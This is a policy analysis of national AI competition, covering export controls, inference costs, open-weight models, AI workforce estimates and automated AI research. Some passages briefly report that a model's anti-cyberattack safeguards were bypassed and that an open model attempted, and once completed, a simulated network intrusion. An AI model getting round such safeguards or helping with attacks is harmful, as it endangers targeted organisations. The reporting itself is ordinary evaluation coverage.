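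Reliability works in the same way. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but as it approaches that limit, the error rate can keep falling by a factor of ten. A health service that automated a million decisions a year would make 10,000 mistakes at 99% accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9%. That difference could matter a great deal to patients, even though the two scores look alike.

Export controls could therefore keep a rival permanently behind in abilities whose value has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that where there is a ceiling, controls only delay the rival, provided its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. In China, chipmaking and algorithms currently supply that growth. The delay could still be long, because the gap in such abilities always widens before it narrows.

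### What falling prices show

The cost of matching a leading AI model falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. Across all the benchmarks, the cost fell 13-fold a year. The rate was about 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later.

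Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of capability fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated that it fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and found no fall in 2026.

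Zhu's figure differs so much partly because it covers list prices per token across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow whichever model is cheapest. A country short of compute can also choose the cheapest model, so the faster estimates are closer to its situation. But those estimates measure the cost of achieving a given test score. One reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that real work also involves failed attempts, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen.

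How long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level of use depends heavily on which estimate of falling costs is right. Suppose the follower's budget for running models is fixed at a seventh of the leader's current budget. If costs fall 13-fold a year, it can afford that level of use, at the same quality, in about nine months. If they fall fivefold a year, it needs 15 months, and if they fall 40% a year, it needs nearly four years.

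Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. About half of the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that the hard tasks models have recently learned often take more steps, and so more computing. A follower with few chips can therefore soon run models that match the recent best, but would struggle to use the newest abilities on a large scale.

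Falling costs also help the leader. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that cheap open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies can also supply any given level of performance more cheaply every year.

### Where buyers still pay for the best

In early 2026 many technology executives treated heavy AI use as a virtue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that by July companies' AI bills were rising without a similar rise in productivity. By September the AI companies themselves were competing on cost, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026).

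Some buyers now divide their work between models. A Chinese commentary, *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), draws on a Wall Street Journal report to describe how the legal AI company Harvey gives routine work to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which passes tasks to Anthropic's Fable 5 if it rates them too hard. The coding company Cursor built a web browser from scratch twice, for just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and for $1,339 with a mixture of its own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Cursor sells Composer, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its cheaper method still used a leading American model for part of the work.

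This is roughly what the theory predicts. Cheap models take over tasks they can do almost as well as possible, and buyers keep paying for the best models on tasks where better performance still matters. *The Price of Progress* found the same division in benchmark results. Open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while the most accurate models were mostly closed.

If routine work moved to cheaper models quickly enough, the leader might no longer earn enough to keep expanding its compute. Fogelson and colleagues note that the compute gap could then shrink. It's too early to tell whether this will happen, because lower prices also attract more use. Mills describes the price war as bad for profit margins but good for demand.

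### National uses: ceilings and contests

For some uses of AI, better performance stops being useful well before it reaches perfection. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a device that obeys a fixed list of spoken commands, which would be no more useful if it understood rare words better. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so any country would gain little from reading them slightly better. Everyday translation is probably similar. Once a translated tax form is accurate and easy to read, a better model adds almost nothing, although translating more forms still takes more chips.

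Routine office work should have a ceiling too, but models may not have reached it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A research organisation's tasks are harder than most office work, but the result suggests that better models would still be worth paying for in many offices. For now, a country with weaker models is at a disadvantage in ordinary work as well.

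Winning a contest requires being better than the opponent. Pilz and colleagues mention law and financial trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can capture most of the profit. Legal work is only partly a contest, because an argument in court has to beat the other side's but a standard contract just has to be good enough. If the winner takes everything and luck plays no part, the leader keeps winning however small its advantage becomes. When luck does play a part, a very small advantage wins only slightly more than half the time.

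Cyber defence is a contest, but the two sides may need different abilities. Attackers need to find flaws, while defenders need to find and repair them, detect intruders and recover from attacks. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader could stay ahead in defence even when its models are no better, because it can run more copies of them or run them faster. Defenders may also benefit because a program contains a limited number of flaws, and once they have all been repaired, a better model gives the attacker nothing to exploit. However, software changes constantly, so defenders would have to keep repeating the search. Kimi K3 was weakest in the longest and hardest attacks, where a lead in compute would be expected to last.

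Military planning resembles a game between two players more than a test with a maximum score. A slightly better planning model would probably matter most between evenly matched forces, since no plan can make up for a severe shortage of weapons or soldiers. Gundlach and colleagues note that in games, the benefits of extra compute may shrink again as players approach perfect play, which could help followers. But war has no fixed rules and each side hides information from the other, so perfect play is probably much further off than in chess.

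Research has no obvious ceiling, because there are always harder problems to solve. Yet a country doesn't have to make a discovery to benefit from it. If a company uses an American model to find a new drug and publishes the result, scientists in China can study it the same day, even if patents limit who may sell the drug. A lead in research lasts longest where the leader can keep its results secret, as it would try to do with new weapons and better ways of building AI.

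## Can open-weight models keep countries with little compute near the frontier?

In early 2026, the best open-weight models were four to six months behind the best closed ones. Any country can download the open-weight models, even if it could not have trained them itself. It avoids the cost of training, but it still needs compute to run them and depends on others to release new ones.

### What a release gives away

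A downloaded copy of an open-weight model has the same abilities as the original, so a country gets the result of a large training run without needing the chips to carry it out. A government can also train its copy further, for example on its own language or laws, which takes far less compute than building a model from scratch. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the extra training that turned its V3 model into R1. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey put the cost of adapting an open model for national use at a few million dollars.

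If a country runs an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody else can switch it off, and sensitive documents can stay inside the country. The country loses this protection if it uses the model through a foreign hosting company, which can withdraw an open model as easily as a closed one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and keep enough chips to run the models.

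An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and reveals only part of how the developer built the model, so a country can modify its copy but can't build the successor from it. If all releases stopped, a model six months behind the frontier would be 18 months behind a year later. At the recent rate of progress measured by METR, the tasks the best models can handle would go from about three times as long as those the older model can handle to about 32 times as long.

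### What it costs to run one

Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s, leaving none for running the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* (龙) gives typical rents of $2 to $4 an hour for a top chip, so renting 64 would cost $1.1–2.2 million a year.

The number of people such an installation can serve depends on its speed. DeepSeek reports that one chip running V4.1 Flash, a fast, cheap open-weight model from September 2026, can read 80,000 tokens a second or write 16,000. In real use, it reaches about 80% of those speeds. A question with 4,000 tokens of new text and a 1,000-token answer therefore takes up one chip for about 0.14 seconds.

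Suppose a ministry has 20,000 officials who each ask 50 questions in an eight-hour day. It needs about 15 chips to handle busy moments, when the load is three times the average. A million members of the public who each ask ten questions a day need about 49. Chips are deployed in groups, however. 卜's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* describes how DeepSeek uses eight-chip machines to read questions and units of 64 to 128 chips to write answers, so the table rounds up to whole machines and units. Its second row assumes that a larger model needs ten times as much computing per question, but Kimi K3's real speed could be quite different.

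| Model | Ministry with 20,000 officials | A million daily users |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash | 72 chips, $1.3–2.5 million a year | 88 chips, $1.5–3.1 million a year |
| Model needing ten times as much computing | 200 chips, $3.5–7 million a year | 544 chips, $9.5–19 million a year |

With V4.1 Flash, the ministry pays nearly as much as the public service because most of its chips sit idle. It could save money by using a smaller, less efficient unit or by sharing chips with other ministries.

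These are only the costs of renting chips. 刘 (2026) points out in *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本* that DeepSeek's published software lacks several parts of a complete online service, including the system that spreads work across machines. An operator has to build those parts and pay engineers to maintain them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is still a small fraction of what it costs to compete at the frontier.

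Agents need much more compute than question-and-answer services, because an agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step. One of DeepSeek's clusters handles 155 trillion tokens a day, enough to give a million users 155 million each. 龙 cites an investor's assumption that 97% of such traffic is text the system has already processed and stored, 2% is new text and 1% is output. If so, the cluster has about 2,000 chips, which would cost $35–70 million a year to rent. A country with the equivalent of 760 H100s could probably run any service in the table, but it could not give a million people agents that use this many tokens.

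### Who uses open models

Developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by October 2025, according to Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face attributes this partly to Qwen's licence, which allows commercial use. The number shows wide interest but is a poor measure of use, since each derivative counts once whether it has millions of users or none.

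A 2026 survey comes closer to measuring use. In July, the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, reported that nearly half of the responding companies backed by the American investor Y Combinator ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Most of them used American hosting companies or their own hardware. The association was campaigning against restrictions on open models, and start-ups are probably keener on cheap models than large companies are. Still, the survey shows that open models also help the country with the most compute. American companies can run them on more chips and build products on them.

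Governments use open models too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Sovereign AI Index, in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that only a handful of countries could build competitive frontier models. Most others adapt open-weight models to local data. Some countries have their own models. The United Arab Emirates has published its Falcon models, and the Indian government supports Sarvam, whose models for Indian languages are used in health care and education. A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

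China may be the best example of a country that used foreign open models to catch up. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that after the first American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's Llama and its design. Within a few years, China had developers close to the frontier. But China also had large technology companies, many skilled researchers and far more chips than most countries, so other countries can't expect the same result from downloading Chinese models today.

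### Access that a government can withdraw

Renting a closed model over the internet gives a country better AI than any open model can, and requires no domestic chips. But the country can lose access quickly, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the reported reason was that someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate its users by nationality.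 Customers who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners use Mythos 5, the more specialised model. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department had by then reviewed its security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, with tighter safeguards on Fable 5. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026) in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

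The interruption lasted 19 days. A country that relied on Chinese open models all year to avoid it would have used AI five to eight months behind the frontier for the other 346 days. Most offices would lose more than they gained from this. A hospital or power company can't stop work for 19 days, so it might accept the weaker models, but it would do better to use the best model it can rent and keep an open one ready. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model for emergencies, and regularly testing the switch between them.

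If a government can restore access to some customers before others, it can also ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A country with a usable open model can more easily refuse such terms, even if it never needs to switch to that model.

The US government could make it harder for these countries to use Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering restrictions on them, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral publicly defended open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and compete with the Chinese ones, lobbied on the other side. Restrictions could not erase copies stored abroad, but they could stop American cloud companies from hosting the models. That would matter to many governments, because about 70%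 of the projects in the Sovereign AI Index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

### Why companies publish, and why they might stop

American companies such as Meta were the early leaders in open-weight models, but Chinese companies now publish most of the best ones. *Artificial Intelligence*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, explains that the leading Western companies keep their best models closed, which left Chinese companies with little competition. Chinese companies publish theirs to attract researchers and developers around the world.

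Hugging Face adds that the shortage of chips probably encouraged Chinese laboratories to share their work, since a laboratory that starts from another's model needs much less compute for training. Publication also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware and software to popular models. If Hugging Face is right, American chip controls helped produce the free models that other countries now use. But DeepSeek's founder also favoured openness on principle, and companies that want foreign users have a reason to publish their models regardless of how many chips they own.

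A company can give a model away and still earn money by running it. DeepSeek's revenue from V4.1 Flash is $38 per chip per hour at off-peak prices, roughly 10 to 20 times the cost of renting the chip. The difference isn't all profit, since much of it may go on storage, networks, staff and training. Competitors can also host the same model, and since October 2026 they have had DeepSeek's own software to run it. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to publish the code for running its future models too.

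Releasing a larger model's weights may carry less commercial risk for a company. Few customers can run Kimi K3 themselves, so most will pay someone to host it, and Moonshot can compete for their business. But the model's size also makes the release less useful to a country with few chips.

Financial pressure could still end open releases. China's leading AI companies earn far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and their investors will eventually want a return. A company that needs more revenue could keep its best model closed to stop others from selling access to it, and publish older or smaller models to stay popular with developers.

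The safety objection is that a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the Week* acknowledges that outsiders can inspect open models more easily, but warns that criminals can also remove the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. In the British and American government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it broke all the way through a simulated company network, which no open-weight model had done before. The closed models were much better at attacking, but their developers can at least block an account or repair a safeguard.

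### China's draft controls

Chinese officials began private talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned regulators that tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad.

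The draft that followed on 16 October is milder than the strictest of those options. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the additions. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data, and behind agents that serve defence, essential infrastructure or central government work. Companies could still export technologies on the separate "restricted" list if they followed its rules.

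AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft AI export rules cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempt technology that is already public, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing mainly wants more control over the transfer of the technology itself to machines abroad.

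The two governments have therefore targeted different kinds of access. The American order of June 2026 stopped a service that foreigners were already using. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' parameters but exempted open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes. China's draft would give officials a say over future downloads but does not cover online services. A country that rents American models and keeps a copy of a Chinese one in reserve could lose the American models overnight, while the Chinese copy would only gradually go out of date.

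So far, Beijing has let releases continue. Within about a week of the draft, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their models for open release and for licensing abroad. MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet published, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to Chinese state television as saying that companies can carry on "as usual". This is good evidence about the next few releases but weaker evidence about later ones, because officials can also delay approval. They may become more cautious as models become more capable, or if someone uses a Chinese open model to attack Chinese targets.

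Baker McKenzie thinks China may be moving towards "selective openness", publishing good models but holding back the best. If Beijing delayed every release by six months, a country that relied on those models would fall from about six months behind the frontier to about a year behind, unless developers elsewhere published something better. The delay would have little effect on countries that could still rent American models, but its full effect on those that Washington had cut off.

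## Does a country's compute set the size of its AI workforce?

Every country that downloads an open-weight model gets the same software, but each can run only as many copies as its chips allow. Once models can do skilled work, each running copy is something like an extra employee. If the United States and China used the same model, the United States, with seven times as much compute, would have about seven times as much AI labour.

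*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, makes this argument most directly. It compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with one factory can still build a flagship product, but a competitor with ten can make far more of it, and more cheaply. RAND puts the American lead in compute at about ten to one and concludes that the United States could use ten times as many "AI employees" in work from drug discovery to logistics. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a similar idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He expected that by about 2027 the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

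The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, is more cautious about timing. Its *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute to oil and expects that "over the coming decade or decades" compute may become directly convertible into many kinds of mental work. IAPS also answers the objection that a chip shortage helps China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. It argues that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips instead of buying as many as they can. But if Chinese engineers doubled the work they got from each chip, the gap in AI labour would still fall from seven times to three and a half times until American companies did the same.

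### From chips to workers

The number of full-time employees whose work a country's chips could match is

*W* = *N* × *s* × *v* × 3,600 × 4.2 / *h*

where *N* is the national stock in H100e, *s* is the share of chip time spent on such work, *v* is the number of tokens one H100e writes per second, and *h* is the number of tokens a model writes to do what a person does in an hour. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The 4.2 reflects the fact that a chip can run for 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40.

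Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second, or about 2,500 per H100-equivalent. The rate per H100-equivalent drops to 750 with 25,000 tokens of input and to about 60 with 128,000, because the model has much more text to process.

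Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives two ways to convert an hour of human work into tokens. The first is based on how fast people think, which is about 380 words a minute, or roughly 30,000 tokens an hour. The second is based on how many tokens GPT-5 used in METR's tests on software tasks that took people an hour, which was typically between 100,000 and 1 million. The middle column of the table below uses 300,000 tokens per hour of human work.

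OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, and *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that cloud services use only half of their capacity on average, because they need spare chips for busy periods. Together, these figures imply that 25% of total compute capacity is used for inference on average. The national share could be lower, because many chips serve other purposes. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The low case therefore assumes that a fifth of the chips run AI workers and are busy half the time.

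| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per H100e | 60 | 750 | 2,500 |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 1 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of chip time | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| AI workers per H100e | 0.09 | 9.5 | 630 |
| United States (14 million H100e) | 1.3 million | 130 million | 8.8 billion |
| China (2 million H100e) | 180,000 | 19 million | 1.3 billion |

The stocks are for the end of 2025, and using today's would more than double every count. The extreme columns are unlikely because they require all three inputs to be at their limits at once. If one input varies while the other two stay at their middle values, the American total ranges from 11 million to 440 million for speed, from 40 million to 1.3 billion for the tokens needed for an hour of work, and only from about 50 million to 260 million for the share of chip time.

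The lowest speed is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as new, but agents mostly reuse text the system has already stored. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test that replays real coding sessions of more than 100,000 tokens, accounts for this reuse. Forkast reports that in the test's first results, Nvidia's GB300 system ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each. At roughly 500 chips per megawatt, that is about 1,500 tokens a second per H100e, twice the middle figure. This leaves the number of tokens needed for an hour of work as the largest uncertainty, which is also the hardest to measure outside software.

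The gap in AI labour may differ from the gap in rated compute. In the same test, according to Nvidia, the GB300 ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, both running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only part of that comes from a higher rated speed, so a country with older chips could have fewer AI workers than its H100e total implies. Nvidia's H20 and some Huawei chips may run models better than their ratings suggest. Epoch AI describes a version of Huawei's Ascend 950, due at the end of 2026, with a fifth of the processing power of Nvidia's GB200 but half its memory bandwidth.

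### Why published estimates disagree

Published counts of AI workers range from 100,000 to 8 billion, partly because they cover different chips and years.

| Estimate | Chips covered | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, by comparison with the brain | OpenAI's inference chips | about 100,000 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | the world's, early 2026 | 6.8 million |
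| Li and Bye, leading models | the world's output, 2025 to 2027 | 140 million to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | the world's output, 2025 to 2027 | 8 billion |

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the tokens in a day of human thought gives 80 million workers. Dividing it instead by the tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million, and combining the two methods gives the figure of 7 million. OpenAI then had about 480,000 H100e for inference. If those chips were busy half the time, the middle assumptions above give 9 million workers, which is close to 7 million. The much lower figure comes from dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which assumes that a model needs as much computation as a person to do the same work.

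*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* finds fewer AI workers worldwide than Epoch AI found at OpenAI alone. One of its three methods calculates how many AI workers the industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion could pay for, which measures demand as much as hardware.

The largest figures come from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, in which Li and Bye (2026) project how many chips memory suppliers can support up to 2027. They count an hour of an agent's running time as an hour of work, regardless of how much the agent gets done. But an agent writing 20 tokens a second produces only 72,000 tokens an hour, so if an hour of human work takes 300,000 tokens, the agent would need about four hours to do it.

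All these counts also assume that a model can do the work. In November 2026, even the best models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so the 130 million figure measures capacity, and the United States does not yet get 130 million people's worth of useful extra work.

### When more workers add little

Cheaper inference raises both countries' totals without changing the ratio. If the cost of running a given model fell 13-fold, the middle estimate would rise to 1.7 billion AI workers for the United States and about 250 million for China. But the sevenfold gap would probably matter less by then, because factors other than the number of AI workers would limit how much work got done.

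A research project might need six months of desk work and six months in a laboratory. Both countries use AI for the desk work, but the leader has seven times as many AI workers and finishes it seven times as fast. The follower then needs 12 months for the whole project and the leader about seven. If both countries get ten times as many AI workers, the follower needs 6.6 months and the leader 6.1. The leader's advantage shrinks from five months to two weeks, although it still has seven times as many workers. Even this estimate assumes that AI workers can divide the desk work perfectly. Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing research and combining the results could limit what millions of AI researchers achieve.

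For work with no such physical bottleneck, demand may be the limit. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for output tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, and it expected a shortage. In October Li and Bye, also writing for Epoch AI, raised the possibility of a glut. AI companies' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually, while output from the planned chips could sell for $2.6–5.3 trillion at current prices, even if only a fifth of their capacity served customers. The two forecasts are easier to reconcile if prices fall, because token use can then grow much faster than spending.

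The value of a lead in compute depends on whether compute is scarce. In a shortage, every extra American chip does work that somebody wants and China cannot match, but in a glut, many of the United States' AI workers would be idle.

Employers also take time to find uses for AI. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which workers in exposed jobs, such as bookkeeping and data entry, used AI for three times as much of the work it could help with as workers in less exposed jobs. Even so, they used it for far less than it could do in theory. In a survey reported by Epoch AI, one in five American workers said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* predicts a "conversion gap" between countries that turn AI into useful work and those that don't. A follower that uses its chips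 well could therefore get more from them than the ratio suggests, although China's idle state-owned data centres show that countries short of chips don't always use them well.

Token counts can also exaggerate how much useful work AI does. Epoch AI calculates from reported figures that Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day, equivalent to three hours of human work at the middle rate. Meta may not have gotten that much more done, given reports in July that companies' AI bills were rising faster than their productivity.

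### Better workers or more of them

A country's choice of model can affect the size of its AI workforce more than a sevenfold gap in chips does. Li and Bye find that the same hardware could run 11 to 57 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with the leading models. A country running V4 Pro on a seventh of the chips would therefore have more agents than one running only the leading models. But the country with more chips can also run V4 Pro, so it can choose between better workers and more of them.

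On some tasks, running more copies of a weaker model makes up for its lower quality. Based on CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 would complete about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro completes half the time. Four copies of V4 Pro would have a 94% chance of at least one success if their mistakes were independent. On a task that V4 Pro completes once in 100 attempts, GPT-5.5 would succeed about one time in eight, and matching that would take 13 copies of V4 Pro under the same assumption.

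Those extra copies help only if there is a way to tell which answer is right. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, so a country could run many agents that each use little compute and keep the answer that works. A legal opinion or a business plan is much harder to check, and a person would have to read all 13. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real numbers are less favourable than these. Adding copies does not help with a task that the model cannot do, so the lag between the two countries' models matters most on the hardest work.

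### Hiring AI workers abroad

A country that owns no chips can still use AI workers by buying their output. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. With input costs included, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If an hour of human work takes 300,000 output tokens, the same work costs $18 from Opus or $3.60 from Kimi. Epoch AI put a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, so a company in a rich country could save a great deal on tasks the models can do. The saving is small or nonexistent where a local clerk earns only a few dollars an hour.

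Renting chips to run an open-weight model could cost much less. At the middle speed, one H100e does about nine hours of human-equivalent work in an hour. Top chips rent for $2–4 an hour, so each hour of human-equivalent work would cost under 50 cents if the chips stay busy, not counting engineers' pay.

Building a data centre takes longer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares the economics of data centres in ten countries. It estimates that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, and that Germany is the slowest of the ten. A 100-megawatt data centre with Blackwell chips would hold roughly 120,000 H100e, enough for about 1.1 million AI workers on the middle assumptions. A country renting that capacity at current prices would pay its owner nearly $200 million a month,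 or about $2.4 billion a year. Renting may still be worthwhile, because the customer keeps any value of the work above the rent.

American chips also serve customers abroad, so the AI workforce serving Americans is smaller than the amount of compute in the country suggests. OpenAI alone has around a billion users worldwide. If a third of the work done on American chips were for foreign customers, the AI labour serving Americans would be a little under five times what China's own chips could supply.

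Countries that rent compute lack control over it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries that host data centres will have more say over who controls AI and how people use it. Europe 2031 adds that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a region that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Renting is also a worse substitute for owning during a shortage, when prices rise and providers ration access. Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours.

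Using ChinaTalk's total for China, which includes chips rented abroad, the United States would have five times China's AI labour, not seven. The licence rule of November 2026 could now cut off China's access to much of that rented compute, while most other countries can still rent as much as they can afford.

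## Could automated AI research make a lead permanent?

AI workers could matter most when their job is AI research. If a country's models help build better models, which then help build even better ones, its lead might keep growing until no follower could catch up. Whether that can happen depends mainly on how fast good ideas run out and how much computing power it takes to test them.

### The feedback loop

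In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe research in general. Applied to AI, it is

yearly improvement in *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β, which falls as *A* rises unless research effort keeps growing.

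When people do the research, companies have to keep hiring to maintain the pace. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even without new chips. If β is larger, automation speeds up research only temporarily.

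Davidson, of the research group Forethought, asks how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles, a question that data might answer. If the answer is more than once, fully automated research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues put the answer at about once, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. That uses a low estimate of efficiency growth, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year, which would raise the answer to 2.1.

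AI does not yet do all the research, so they also ask how much a better model helps human researchers. By their calculation, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold.

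This result would reverse if efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, because the threshold would then drop to about 7%, below the 9%. But the fourfold gain is self-reported and, according to the paper, very likely too high. It also covers engineering tasks rather than research as a whole. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's nine economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

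### What a fixed lag means when progress accelerates

Suppose a leader's software doubles in the first 12 months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. A follower moves along the same curve, eight months behind.

| Months since the start | Leader's software, compared with its starting level | Leader's software, compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
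| 24 | 5 times | 2 times |
| 36 | 28 times | 3.4 times |
| 44 | 400 times | 14 times |
| 47 | 11,000 times | 200 times |

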